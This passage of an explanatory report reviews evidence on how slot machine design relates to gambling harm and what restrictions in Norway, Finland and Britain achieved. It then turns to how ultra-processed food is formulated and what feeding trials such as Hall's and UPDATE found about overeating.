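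Modern machines also replace coins with credits, which players load from banknotes, printed tickets or cards. With credits, players don't have to stop to feed in coins, and their losses are harder to follow. Lobstermania, for example, shows the player's balance in dollars but each payout in credits. There is little direct evidence on credits. In the experiment on speed, displaying amounts in credits instead of dollars did not significantly change how exciting players found a machine or whether they preferred it, but those ratings don't measure whether people lose track of their spending.

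### Unpredictable payouts and the machine zone

Slot machines pay at random, so any spin might win. Unpredictability can strengthen motivation because dopamine activity partly tracks the difference between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. If a reward always follows a signal, this difference shrinks to zero as the animal learns. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* explains that if the reward is random, the difference never disappears, and the signal can keep motivating the animal.

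Robinson and Berridge review animal experiments in which uncertain rewards also increased later responses to amphetamine and the amount of the drug animals took. In *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli*, rats given unpredictable rewards for 15 days later reacted more strongly to amphetamine. The researchers call this support provisional, and the effect was smaller than in an earlier study that lasted 55 days and required the rats to work for the reward. These experiments don't show that random payouts alone make people gamble compulsively. Lottery tickets are unpredictable too, and researchers generally rank them among the least intense forms of gambling.

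Many of the people Schüll interviewed had stopped caring about the payouts. Mollie, a hotel reservations clerk, spent whole paychecks on two-day video poker binges and cashed in her life insurance to continue. At first she was excited about winning, but later she put her winnings straight back into the machine, aiming "to stay in that machine zone where nothing else matters". Others described being in a trance or on autopilot. According to MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction*, one player even resented jackpots because she had to wait while the machine counted them up.

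Another interviewee, Sharon, said the machines were "one of the few places I'm certain about anything". The outcome was left to chance, but she could rely on the routine. Every time she paid, she would get new cards, press the buttons and either win or lose. *Addictive Motivational Scaffolds and the Structure of Social Media* also distinguishes the uncertain reward from the dependable state that play produces. Random payouts may draw people in, while fast play and frequent small payouts keep them from being interrupted.

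These accounts are good evidence of what compulsive machine gambling can be like, but not of what most players experience, because Schüll concentrated on people whose gambling had become a serious problem. The designers Schüll met talked about raising profits, not about addicting people, and could make machines more absorbing without considering what happened to someone like Mollie.

### How researchers measure gambling harm

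The Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI) has nine questions about the past 12 months, such as whether people have bet more than they could afford to lose or felt guilty about their gambling. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 27. In the sound experiment, Dixon and colleagues classed people who scored 3 to 7 as at moderate risk and those who scored 8 or more as problem gamblers. Someone can reach 8 by answering "sometimes" to eight questions or by having a few problems almost constantly, so two people with the same score may need different help.

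The PGSI relies on what people remember and are willing to admit. Account records are more reliable for spending, and many casinos already have them because regular players use loyalty cards. *Electronic Gaming Machine Consumers' Understanding of Past & Future Spending* linked survey answers from customers of a Sydney club to the club's data, after earlier research had found that people tended to underestimate their losses. The PGSI and account records work best together, because one venue's records miss gambling elsewhere and no spending record shows whether the player could afford the loss or had meant to stop.

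Researchers have also estimated how much of the industry's revenue comes from people with gambling problems. Australia's Productivity Commission put their share of spending on gaming machines at around 40% in 2010. Schüll cites estimates of 30% to 60% of gambling revenue. Harrigan and Dixon cite about 60% for slot machines in Ontario in 2002–03, or 1.8 billion dollars, compared with 22% for casino table games. The estimates vary widely, partly because researchers differ in how they define problem gamblers and measure spending.

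Problem gamblers are only a few percent of the general population, but by some estimates they are 20% of regular gamblers. If that 20% supplied 60% of the revenue from regular gamblers, they would spend, on average, six times as much as the others. Some concentration is inevitable because heavy spending contributes to a high score on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), but it still gives operators a financial reason not to reduce compulsive use.

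### Do the machines create problems or attract them?

People who are anxious, depressed or already gambling heavily may seek out slot machines as an escape. Many players would then be troubled even if the machines' design did no harm. The gambling industry favours a version of this argument, that only a small, predisposed minority develops problems.

Some of the evidence against the machines is open to this objection. In the 1980s, the typical member of Gamblers Anonymous in Las Vegas had bet on cards or sports. By 2000, more than 90% of patients at one clinic there were being treated for video gambling. But the share of Las Vegas residents who preferred machines to other gambling also rose, from 30% in 1984 to 78% in 1994. Most of the change among people seeking help could have happened even if machines were no more harmful than cards.

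How quickly problems develop is harder to explain by personality. Schüll cites a 2002 study in which regular players of video gambling machines became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers. This was true even of people who had previously gambled in other ways without trouble. Comparing these people with their own past partly controls for personality, though some may have turned to machines because their lives were already getting worse.

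In the laboratory, researchers decide which sounds or results each person gets, so the differences can't be due to who chose to play. Krébesz, Ötvös and Fekete (2023), in *Non-problem gamblers show the same cognitive distortions while playing slot machines*, found that ordinary people talked about a simulated machine in some of the same mistaken ways as people with gambling problems, but did not lose control of their play. Evidently, the design features can mislead almost anyone for a few minutes, but compulsive use requires something more, such as months of access, a need to escape, or both.

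The Productivity Commission concluded in 2010 that gamblers' problems resulted as much from the machines, their accessibility and the conduct of venues as from the gamblers' own traits. "As much" is a judgement, because no experiment has measured the two shares. Both explanations can also apply to the same person. If someone like Sharon chooses a machine because its fast, continuous play shuts out the world, a slower machine might do her less harm, even though the design did not create her wish to escape. Schüll doubts the value of slowing machines down, because a slower machine might just take longer to empty her account.

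## What happened when governments restricted slot machines

Governments have removed slot machines, capped stakes, required players to set limits and banned misleading sounds and displays. Most of these rules took effect across a whole country or state at once, so researchers can compare gambling before and after but usually have no similar group of people who kept the old machines. Finland is the main exception, because machines there closed in some places and stayed open in others.

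### Nevada's ruling on near misses

In an early attempt to regulate how slot machines display losses, Nevada ruled in 1989 that the manufacturer Universal could not use software that first determined that the player had lost and then picked a near miss to show. Designers could still make near misses common by assigning more virtual stops to the blanks beside the jackpot symbol. This was permitted because a single random draw determined both the result and the display.

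Nevada had regulated how the software arrived at a display but had not restricted what the player saw. A stricter rule could have limited how often a symbol appears next to the payline relative to how often it lands on it. That might not have shortened play much, because the evidence that such near misses keep people gambling is weak.

### Norway removes its machines

In 2001 over 100 private companies ran about 19,000 slot machines in Norway, in places such as grocery stores and bus stations. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) describes how the government replaced them. From July 2006 the machines could take only coins, and a year later they were gone. From 2009 the state-owned company Norsk Tipping introduced new terminals called Multix, with about a fifth as many terminals as there had been slot machines. Players need a personal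 card to use one, and the system limits how much they can lose.

Banning banknotes alone cut machine turnover by 40%, according to *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling*. People could still lose as much as before, but they had to keep feeding in coins. Rossow (2014) reports that problem gambling then fell among young people but not adults.

Removing the machines had a much larger effect on who played. These are the shares of people in Norwegian surveys who had gambled in each way during the past year:

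| Type of gambling | 2005–07 | 2008–13 | 2014–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines or Multix | 18.7% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Games in bingo halls | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Foreign websites | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Online casino games, bingo and scratch games | 0.7% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Any gambling | 82.1% | 76.3% | 72.7% |

Some players evidently moved to bingo halls or websites, but far fewer than stopped using slot machines. The larger rise in online games came after Norsk Tipping launched its own in 2014.

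Revenue figures also suggest that most of the money spent on slot machines did not move to other gambling. In 2005, slot machines brought in about 5.3 billion of Norway's 11.7 billion kroner in gambling revenue (45%). By 2008 total revenue was 7.9 billion, so other gambling had grown by about 1.5 billion. Even if all of that growth came from former slot machine players, it replaced less than 30% of what the machines had earned. The share could be higher if the figures don't fully count spending on foreign websites.

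Calls to the national gambling helpline fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008. Over the same period, the share of people at moderate risk or worse (a score of at least 3 on the Problem Gambling Severity Index) fell from 5.5% to 3.6%. It was 4.4% in 2010, 3.0% in 2013 and 4.5% in 2019. Engebø and colleagues warn that these surveys used different methods. The rise by 2019 also came as online gambling spread, so it doesn't show that removing the machines had failed.

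Studies that followed individual players had different results. *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009) surveyed 1,293 machine players before and after the removal and found less gambling and fewer problems. But people surveyed when they are gambling heavily often gamble less later anyway. In a follow-up from 2007 to 2009, SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, found no significant change among people with gambling problems.

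Norway's removal of slot machines very likely reduced gambling, because slot machine play fell so far and so suddenly. It probably also reduced harm for some years, but the evidence is less consistent. Gambling participation was also falling in Sweden and Denmark, so the removal did not cause all of Norway's overall decline.

### Finland tests where players go

Under Finland's pandemic rules, the region of Central Finland closed its slot machines from November 2020 to May 2021 while neighbouring North Savo kept them open, which created something close to an experiment. *The effects of limiting access to gambling* (Buri, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two regions using records from the state gambling company, Veikkaus. The closures reduced the total amount staked by 36%. Stakes on other gambling in shops and similar places rose by 6%, and online stakes did not change measurably.

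The same team then studied 486 shops, bars and other outlets that stopped offering slot machines in 2022 and 2023. It compared 14,830 people who had played at these outlets with 324,439 who had not. The outlets had accounted for an average of 45% of the first group's slot machine play, but the group's slot machine play fell by only about 16%. Roughly two thirds of the play at these outlets therefore moved to other machines. The group's total gambling fell by 6%.

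Heavy players found substitutes more easily. Among the fifth of players who had staked the most, slot machine play fell by 13% and other gambling rose by 8%, but total gambling still fell by 6%. Among the lightest players, slot machine play fell by 58% and total gambling by 14%. The heaviest group still made the larger cut in the amount of money staked, because it had staked over 100 times as much as the lightest.

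Removing some machines does not always reduce gambling revenue. The review *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* reports that revenue rose after South Australia reduced the number of machines allowed in each venue. Most gamblers noticed the change, but only a minority said they gambled less. The remaining machines may have been busier.

The main gap in the Finnish data is foreign websites, which take about half of Finland's online gambling. Google searches for online casinos did not rise more in Central Finland than in North Savo, though searches are an imperfect guide to spending. Veikkaus's annual revenue fell by €659 million between 2019 and 2023, while a consultancy estimates that foreign sites' revenue rose by only about €100 million between 2019 and 2022. The shift to foreign sites was probably limited, but it could be larger among people with the most serious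 gambling problems.

### Britain's £2 limit in betting shops

Fixed-odds betting terminals are machines in British betting shops that once accepted bets of up to £100 every 20 seconds. In April 2019 the government cut the maximum stake to £2. It had expected the cut to reduce revenue from the machines by £980 million a year, according to an official review of the plan (RPC, 2018). It thought 45% of that revenue would return through other gambling, leaving a net loss of £540 million a year.

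In the first year, revenue from the terminals fell by 99%, or about £1.2 billion, according to *Industry Statistics* (2020) from the Gambling Commission, the national regulator. Revenue from B3 machines, another type, rose by £435 million, replacing about 36% of the loss. Online gambling also grew by £426 million. If both increases came entirely from former terminal players, 72% of the lost revenue moved to other gambling, but online gambling may well have grown anyway.

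Revenue from all gaming machines still fell by 26%. The number of betting shops fell by 8%, although it had already been falling for years. Shops' calls to the police dropped from 2,907 in 2018 to 1,803 in 2019 (GGB News, *Reduced Stakes Reduced Calls to Police from Bookies*), but the regulator said other factors had contributed.

It is much harder to tell whether fewer people had gambling problems. Velvet Glove Iron Fist's *FOBTs* (2022), a critical blog post, points out that a survey of 4,018 people in 2022 found only 11 problem gamblers, or 0.3%, compared with 0.5% in 2018. The post overstates the margin of error, but it is right that so few cases make the estimate imprecise. The true figure in 2022 could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.1% to 0.5%. The pandemic had also disrupted gambling between 2018 and 2022.

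Losses on a fast machine can still add up under a £2 stake limit. In early 2026, the average session on a betting shop machine had 132 spins and cost the player £12.48, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026).

### Britain's rules for online slots

In October 2021 the Gambling Commission banned autoplay on online slots, along with features that speed up play or make players think they control the result. It also banned winning sounds and images when a payout is no larger than the stake, and required games to show players their net losses and time spent. According to the law firm Harris Hagan, the rules also set a minimum of 2.5 seconds per spin and banned playing several slots at once from one account.

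The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* compared the six months before the changes with the six months after. The share of sessions lasting over an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%, but the number of sessions rose from 32.6 million to 39.2 million a month, so there were about 6% more long sessions. The share of accounts losing over £1,000 a month fell from 1.9% to 1.7%.

The regulator called this a positive effect on the intensity of play. But its executive summary also reports no significant change in people's ability to stop when they had intended to, which is the evaluation's most relevant measure for compulsive use. The rules may still have helped in ways this measure doesn't capture, and many players had already been spinning more slowly than the new limit. All the rules took effect together, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the ban on celebrating disguised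 losses.

In 2025 Britain added stake limits of £5 per spin from April and £2 for people aged 18 to 24 from May. The newest figures cover the largest online operators, and the averages below use the monthly totals in Gambling Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to March 2026* (2026):

| Online slots | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players' total losses | £689 million | £773 million |
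| Average loss per spin | 2.9p | 3.1p |
| Average loss per session | £4.01 | £3.82 |
| Average monthly loss per active account | £50.57 | £53.59 |
| Sessions over an hour | 5.9% | 4.4% |

Some operators changed how they measure sessions during the year, so the encouraging session figures may not reflect a real change in play. Losses per account don't depend on that measurement, and they rose by 6%. Losses might have risen more without the limits, so the increase doesn't show that the limits failed. Few spins were above £5 before the limits, so a large benefit to a small group of high-stakes players could leave the average almost unchanged. The tables don't separate players by age, so they can't show whether the lower limit helped young adults.

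NatCen, an independent research centre, is evaluating the stake limits using surveys, interviews and operators' data, and its report is due by the end of 2026 (Sutcliffe, 2026, *Evaluation update*).

### Voluntary and compulsory limits

A stake limit restricts the size of each bet but not the total someone can lose in a night. Loss limits, which can be voluntary or compulsory, restrict that total directly.

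In 2015, the Australian state of Victoria introduced YourPlay, a voluntary system that lets slot machine players use a card to set limits on time and money. Few players in pubs and clubs have done so. In December 2023, Victoria made it compulsory to use a card when playing the machines at Melbourne's Crown casino.

Reminding people to set a limit may not help much either. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, a randomized trial, tested a single prompt on new customers of a gambling site. Its researchers acknowledge that such a prompt may be too weak to have a substantial effect, and note that the trial tested the prompt, not the limits themselves. Comparing people who chose different limits doesn't show whether limits reduce gambling. In *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior*, people who set higher limits in 2021 placed more bets in 2023,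 but they may have chosen high limits because they planned to gamble heavily.

Compulsory limits also apply to gamblers who would never set one voluntarily. Finland began requiring identification at most slot machines in January 2021 and personal loss limits that September. Marionneau, Selin and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Availability restrictions and mandatory precommitment in land-based gambling* that each change reduced total gambling revenue by about 9% of its early 2019 level. They found no lasting shift from slot machines to Veikkaus's online games. But the pandemic and the removal of machines overlapped with these changes, and there was no exempt region to use as a comparison, so these estimates are much less reliable than those from the closures.

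Players may accept a compulsory limit. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* cites a survey of 2,352 online customers of Norsk Tipping, in which four fifths approved of the company's overall loss limit. Very few said they gambled elsewhere after reaching their own limit, but the survey did not include anyone who had already left for another company.

Britain is also introducing limits on physical machines. From June 2027, new machines in a class that includes those in betting shops must have time and loss limits (Tupikova, 2026, *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*). Existing machines are exempt, so many players may not notice a difference for years.

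### Messages, phone calls and enforced breaks

Messages leave players free to continue, and they seem to work least well for the people who most need to stop. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a system that rated players green, yellow or red by how risky their gambling looked. Compared with a control group, green and yellow players reduced their betting over 24 weeks, but red players did not.

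Norsk Tipping randomly assigned about 3,000 heavy gamblers to receive a phone call, a letter or nothing. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* reports that over the next year, expected losses (the amount staked multiplied by the house's advantage) fell by 30% in the phone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% in the control group. The call therefore reduced expected losses by about 23 percentage points more than no contact did, a large effect for a single conversation. The company could use information that only it had to decide whom to call, whereas a helpline has to wait for people to call.

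Finland's pandemic closures forced a break from slot machines of almost six months. If much of the gambling had been habit, some players might have stayed away after the machines reopened. Buri and colleagues looked for a lasting effect over the following year and found none. A break of a few minutes during a session works differently, because it gives people a chance to leave before losing more. But it probably won't change how much they gamble in the following months.

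### What restrictions cost other people

The gambling industry also objects that restrictions spoil a harmless pastime. The Finnish closures give this objection some support, because light players cut back by the largest percentage. Most of them probably lost a small pleasure and avoided no serious harm. A loss limit is better targeted, because people who never reach it have to register but can otherwise play as before. Britain's design rules also seem to have done ordinary players little harm, since the regulator found no evidence that leisure gamblers enjoyed online slots less.

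Lost revenue is a cost, especially when the state owns the gambling company, as in Finland and Norway. But people who lose less on slot machines have more to spend on other things, which governments also tax. *High Stakes*, the British government's 2023 plan for gambling reform, projected about £812 million in lost gambling revenue. Focus Gaming News' *UK gambling reforms estimated to have limited economic impact in new study* reports that economists expect this to have little effect on the wider economy. So far, British gambling companies have kept growing. *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that online casino revenue rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion in the year to March 2026.

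### Which rules have the best evidence

The best-supported way to reduce gambling is to make machines unavailable across a wide area. A comparison of two Finnish regions provides strong causal evidence for this, and Norway's experience shows that most former players can stay away from slot machines for more than a decade. When only some machines close, much of the play moves to the others. The Finnish comparison measured gambling but not harm, so the evidence that gambling problems also fall comes mainly from Norway's less consistent surveys and helpline records.

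Compulsory loss limits come next. They probably work better than voluntary ones, but no country has tested them separately from other changes. Norway's new terminals were fewer, required a card and capped losses, and any of these changes could explain why play stayed low. Stake limits clearly reduce revenue from the machines they cover, though Britain's experience suggests that at least a third of the lost revenue may move elsewhere. The evidence for changing the speed, sounds and displays of online slots is weaker still, because Britain's evaluation found only small changes and had no comparison group.

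Bet size may matter more than speed of play. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling* describes a study in which people using machines with a $1 maximum bet played for less time and lost less money, while slower machines made no significant difference. To test loss limits more directly, the researchers behind the deposit prompt suggest that a gambling company randomly assign customers compulsory limits of different sizes.

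## How ultra-processed food is formulated, and what feeding trials found

Food companies adjust recipes much as slot machine makers adjust odds, sounds and speed, by trying variations and measuring how people respond. It is easier to test whether the resulting foods lead to overeating than whether the machines lead to excessive gambling. Researchers can hardly assign people to weeks of gambling, but they have supplied all of volunteers' food for weeks at a time and weighed the leftovers.

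### The bliss point

Most people like a drink more as it gets sweeter, up to a point. The sweetness they like best is called the "bliss point", a term that the market researcher Howard Moskowitz helped popularize. Companies can look for the level of salt or fat that people like best in the same way. *Shared Concerns and Opportunity for Joint Action in Creating a Food Environment* describes industry research on the ideal sweetness of different foods, and notes that companies make children's breakfast foods sweeter because children prefer them that way.

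Suppose a tasting panel tries a drink with 6%, 10% and 14% sugar and gives the three versions average scores of 50, 74 and 66 out of 100. If s is the percentage of sugar, a simple curve through these scores is:

- liking = 74 + 2(s − 10) − (s − 10)²

The curve peaks at 11% sugar, with a predicted score of 75, though nobody on the panel tasted that version. A reward model similarly predicts how people would rate outputs they haven't rated.

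A company can use this method without wanting anyone to overeat. According to *The Purpose of Food Processing and Ultra-Processed Food*, companies run tasting tests so that shoppers will choose their product, and their biggest worry about healthier recipes is that customers will enjoy them less and switch to a competitor. But a score based on a few sips doesn't measure how much of the drink someone finishes at home, or whether they later wish they had drunk less.

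### Making the next bite more likely

Some foods are formulated more directly to make people eat more. In *From Tobacco to Ultraprocessed Food*, Gearhardt, Brownell and Brandt (2026) quote a television interview with two flavour designers from Givaudan, one of the world's largest flavour companies. The designers wanted a burst of flavour that soon fades, because "you're not going to eat more of it if it lingers". This effect is very close to what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

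Texture also affects how much people eat. Manufacturers often remove fibre and water, and some use enzymes that break down starch much as saliva does, which helps puffed snacks melt in the mouth. Soft food is quick to eat, and dry food has more calories per gram, so people can eat a lot of calories before they feel full.

Many products also combine fat with refined carbohydrates or salt. The foods people most often describe as addictive, such as chocolate, ice cream, potato chips and pizza, are typically 25% to 50% carbohydrate and 10% to 35% fat by weight. A banana is about 22% carbohydrate and has almost no fat. Gearhardt and colleagues write that such mixtures are almost nonexistent in nature, though home-baked cakes have them too. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* lists nine properties that might explain the appeal of ultra-processed food and finds that none is unique to it. Ultra-processed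 foods often have seven or more of these properties, while less processed foods have two or three at most.

### When tobacco companies owned food brands

From the 1980s to the early 2000s, the tobacco companies R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris owned some of the largest American food companies, including Kraft, General Foods and Nabisco. *US tobacco companies selectively disseminated hyper-palatable foods into the US food system* (Fazzino, Jun and colleagues, 2023) used industry documents to identify tobacco-owned brands, then compared 105 of their foods with 587 others from 1988 to 2001. The study classed foods as hyper-palatable if they had certain combinations of fat and salt, fat and sugar, or carbohydrates and salt.

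Foods owned by tobacco companies were 29% more likely to be hyper-palatable because of fat and salt, and 80% more likely to be hyper-palatable because of carbohydrates and salt. Both combinations include salt, but *The battle over “food addiction”* describes the study as evidence that tobacco companies raised the sugar content of their products.

The tobacco companies may have bought brands that already made hyper-palatable foods. Fazzino acknowledges in KU Life Span Institute's *Study Shows Food from Tobacco-owned brands more 'hyperpalatable' than competitors' food* that the data can't show what the companies intended. By 2018, more than 57% of foods were hyper-palatable because of fat and salt, whether or not a tobacco company had once owned the brand.

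Company documents are better evidence of intent. Health Policy Watch reports that Laura Schmidt, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, used them to study Lunchables, a ready-made food for children. She found that Philip Morris had used its expertise in cigarette design and flavouring to develop the product. In an interview with Michigan Public (2026), Fazzino says the companies also borrowed the idea of light cigarettes, developing "light" foods to keep customers who might otherwise have given up products such as cheese for health reasons.

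### The comparison with cigarettes

In a paper in the health policy journal *Milbank Quarterly*, Gearhardt and colleagues argue that many ultra-processed foods have more in common with cigarettes than with fruit or vegetables, because in both cases companies turn a plant into something that delivers a reward quickly and in the right dose.

Most cigarettes contain 1% to 2% nicotine by weight. With less, smokers might feel little effect, and with more they could feel sick. Manufacturers also treat tobacco with ammonia, which is thought to help the body absorb nicotine. Tomatoes and aubergines contain traces of nicotine too, but nobody becomes addicted to them, so dose and speed of delivery evidently matter as well as the substance. In ultra-processed food, refined carbohydrates and fats play the role that nicotine plays in cigarettes, and processing makes them quicker to digest.

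The comparison between cigarettes and ultra-processed food is weakest on dose. Cigarettes have to keep nicotine within a narrow range, but Gearhardt and colleagues acknowledge that people enjoy sugar at anything from about 10% in soda to 99% in hard candy. Their method was also likely to turn up similarities, because they took a list of engineering strategies from the history of cigarettes and looked for the same strategies in food. They describe the result as a conceptual analysis, not a systematic review. They make a good case that the two industries have used similar techniques, but only experiments can show whether those techniques make people eat more.

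### Two weeks on each diet in a research hospital

In the best-known experiment, Kevin Hall, then at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and colleagues admitted ten men and ten women to a research hospital for 28 days (Hall, Ayuketah et al., 2019, *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain*). Each person spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. They got three meals a day and unlimited snacks, with about twice as many calories as they needed, and could eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals served on the two diets had about the same amounts of calories, fat, carbohydrate, sugar, salt and fibre.

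People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet (95% confidence interval roughly 290 to 730). All the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat. On average, people gained 0.9 kg on this diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other. Less than half of each change was body fat, and some of the rest was probably water, because people ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet.

Surveys can't establish cause the way a trial can. *Ultra-Processed Food Addiction* cites four long-term studies in which the quarter of people who ate the most ultra-processed food had a 25% to 62% higher risk of death than the quarter who ate the least. But heavy consumers may also have less money, less time or worse health to begin with, and researchers can never adjust for every difference. People also misreport what they eat. In Hall's trial, the researchers decided what each person was offered and compared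 the same person's intake on both diets, so income or personality can't explain the extra calories. However, the trial was far too short to measure heart disease or cancer. The food was also free and ready to eat, so the trial doesn't show what people would choose in a shop.

The trial was not designed to find out which property of the food was responsible, but it offers some clues. People rated the two diets about equally pleasant, which seems to count against the bliss point as the explanation. But they gave these ratings after the first bite, so the trial didn't measure whether they still enjoyed the food later in the meal. People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 calories a minute.

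Energy density, the number of calories per gram, is another possible cause. The diets matched on this only because the ultra-processed meals included drinks with added fibre. Without the drinks, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 calories per gram and the unprocessed meals 1.06. Drinks do little to fill people up, so the difference in the solid food probably mattered. The ultra-processed diet also had slightly less protein. People may have eaten more to get enough of it, but Hall and colleagues estimate that this could explain at most about half of the extra calories.

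The difference in calorie intake nearly disappeared on the one day each week that participants spent in a chamber that measured their energy use. They ate a separate menu there, and averaged 2,651 calories on the ultra-processed diet and 2,627 on the unprocessed one. Being in the chamber may have changed how they ate, or the effect may depend heavily on which ultra-processed foods are on the menu.

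The gap may also have been closing. Daily intake fell by about 25 calories with each day on the ultra-processed diet, and more slowly on the unprocessed diet. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the gap would have disappeared after about five weeks.

### Eight weeks on each diet at home

A British trial called UPDATE lasted long enough to test this. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (2025), Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, including Hall, recruited 55 hospital staff who were overweight or obese, 50 of them women. The team delivered free food to their homes for two eight-week periods, one on an ultra-processed diet and one on a minimally processed diet, with a four-week break in between. Participants could again eat as much as they wanted.

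Both diets followed the British government's healthy-eating guidance. The ultra-processed diet included products such as breakfast cereals, ready meals and plant-based alternatives to meat or dairy, chosen to meet recommended levels of fat, sugar, salt and fibre.

| | Hall's trial | UPDATE |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each diet | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Weight change, ultra-processed | +0.9 kg | −0.9 kg |
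| Weight change, less processed | −0.9 kg | −1.8 kg |

In UPDATE, people lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one, a difference of about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.87). Almost all the additional loss was body fat. People also found it easier to control cravings on the minimally processed diet.

But they lost weight on the ultra-processed diet too. Before the trial, they got about two thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food, so this loss probably came from eating healthier products, with little change in the amount of processing. Their LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, fell more on the ultra-processed diet, while their triglycerides, a blood fat, fell more on the minimally processed one.

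Twelve people dropped out, ten while on the minimally processed diet, two during the break and none while on the ultra-processed diet. A diet that people abandon won't help them much outside a trial. Participants also gave the minimally processed food lower ratings for taste and for delivery and preparation, so some of the extra weight loss may have come from people eating less because they enjoyed the food less.

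### Which property makes people eat more?

Hall's trial and UPDATE compared whole diets that differed in many ways. Later trials keep the food ultra-processed and change one property. In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (2025), Forde, Heuven and colleagues gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for 14 days each. The texture of the food made people eat slowly on one diet and quickly on the other, and this affected their calorie intake throughout. The degree of processing can't explain the difference, since both diets were ultra-processed.

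Protein also has some effect. In *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance*, 21 young adults spent 54 hours on each of two equally palatable ultra-processed diets, one with 30% protein and the other with 13%. On the 30% diet, they ate 196 fewer calories a day and burned 128 more. They still took in 18% more energy than they used, compared with 32% more on the 13% diet.

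Hall's old institute has run a larger trial to separate energy density from hyper-palatability. BiotechHunter's *Effect of Ultra-processed Versus Unprocessed Diets on Energy Metabolism* reproduces its registration, which lists 66 participants and four diets:

| Diet | Energy density | Hyper-palatable food |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-processed | High | High |
| Ultra-processed | High | Low |
| Ultra-processed | Low | Low |
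| Unprocessed | Low | Low |

Comparing the two energy-dense diets should show whether hyper-palatable food makes people eat more. If people eat more on the ultra-processed diet low in both energy density and hyper-palatable food than on the unprocessed diet, something else about processing must be responsible. The trial finished in August 2025.

So far, the evidence favours the view in *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* that energy density and eating speed matter more than taste. Ludwig (2026), in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*, also questions the emphasis on taste, but proposes looking at how food affects metabolism. The effect of energy density isn't automatic, though. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, a reanalysis of the meals in Hall's trial, concludes that people do respond to the calories in energy-rich meals.

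If eating speed and calorie density are the main causes of overeating, a company could make food that people overeat without measuring how much they eat. It would only need to keep the soft, calorie-dense recipes that sold well.

### Is the NOVA category precise enough?

These trials used the NOVA classification, which sorts food into four groups by how and why it was processed: unprocessed or minimally processed food, cooking ingredients, processed food and ultra-processed food. To classify a food, researchers often check its list of ingredients. Dicken and colleagues, for example, looked for industrial ingredients such as cosmetic additives.

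Critics say the category is too imprecise. It puts many breakfast cereals and mass-produced breads in the same group as sweets, and *Nova fails to appreciate the value of plant‐based meat and dairy alternatives* points out that neither energy density nor nutrient content affects the classification. Classifying foods can also require judgement. *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*, a review of trials, notes that Hall's paper did not explain who classified the foods or how reliably.

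Defenders reply that critics misunderstand the role of energy density and texture. *The Purpose of Food Processing and Ultra-Processed Food* argues that these properties are part of how ultra-processed food causes harm, because commercial pressure pushes companies towards energy-dense, highly palatable products. If energy density explained all 508 extra calories in Hall's trial, an analysis that held density constant would find that ultra-processing had no effect, but people who switched to the ultra-processed diet would still eat more.

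This is a good reason to study the category, but a weaker reason to regulate every product in it. Participants in UPDATE lost weight on carefully chosen ultra-processed food, and a rule that treated their breakfast cereal like candy would give companies no reason to improve the cereal. A rule based on density or hyper-palatability would be more precise, though it would cover different products. *Examination of hyper-palatable foods and their nutrient characteristics using globally crowdsourced data* finds that the hyper-palatable and ultra-processed categories overlap only partly and recommends studying them separately.

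Brazil's dietary guidelines tell people to avoid ultra-processed food, but expert committees in Britain and the United States found too little evidence to include the category in their countries' guidelines.

### Is ultra-processed food addictive?

The 508 extra calories a day that Hall's volunteers ate don't in themselves show compulsive use, because the volunteers were free to eat as much as they liked and most had no reason to hold back. To show addiction, researchers would need evidence that people try to stop and can't.

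Researchers usually measure food addiction with the Yale Food Addiction Scale, which Gearhardt and Brownell helped develop. It adapts the criteria for drug addiction to food and includes questions about whether, in the past year, people ate more than they had planned, failed to cut down or continued despite harm. The current version covers 11 symptoms. People meet the threshold if they have at least two and their eating causes significant distress or interferes with their lives. About 14% of adults and 12% of children meet it, according to a 2023 analysis in the *BMJ*.

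Critics object that these figures depend on self-reports and that using the scale to prove food addiction is circular. A high score on a questionnaire that replaces "drugs" with "food" shows that someone struggles with eating, but not that the food acts like a drug. Brownell (2026) reports in *Food engineering is fueling preventable disease* that high scorers also tend to binge more often, so the scale may partly measure eating disorders that doctors already recognize. Some critics prefer the term "eating addiction", which frames the problem as behavioural.

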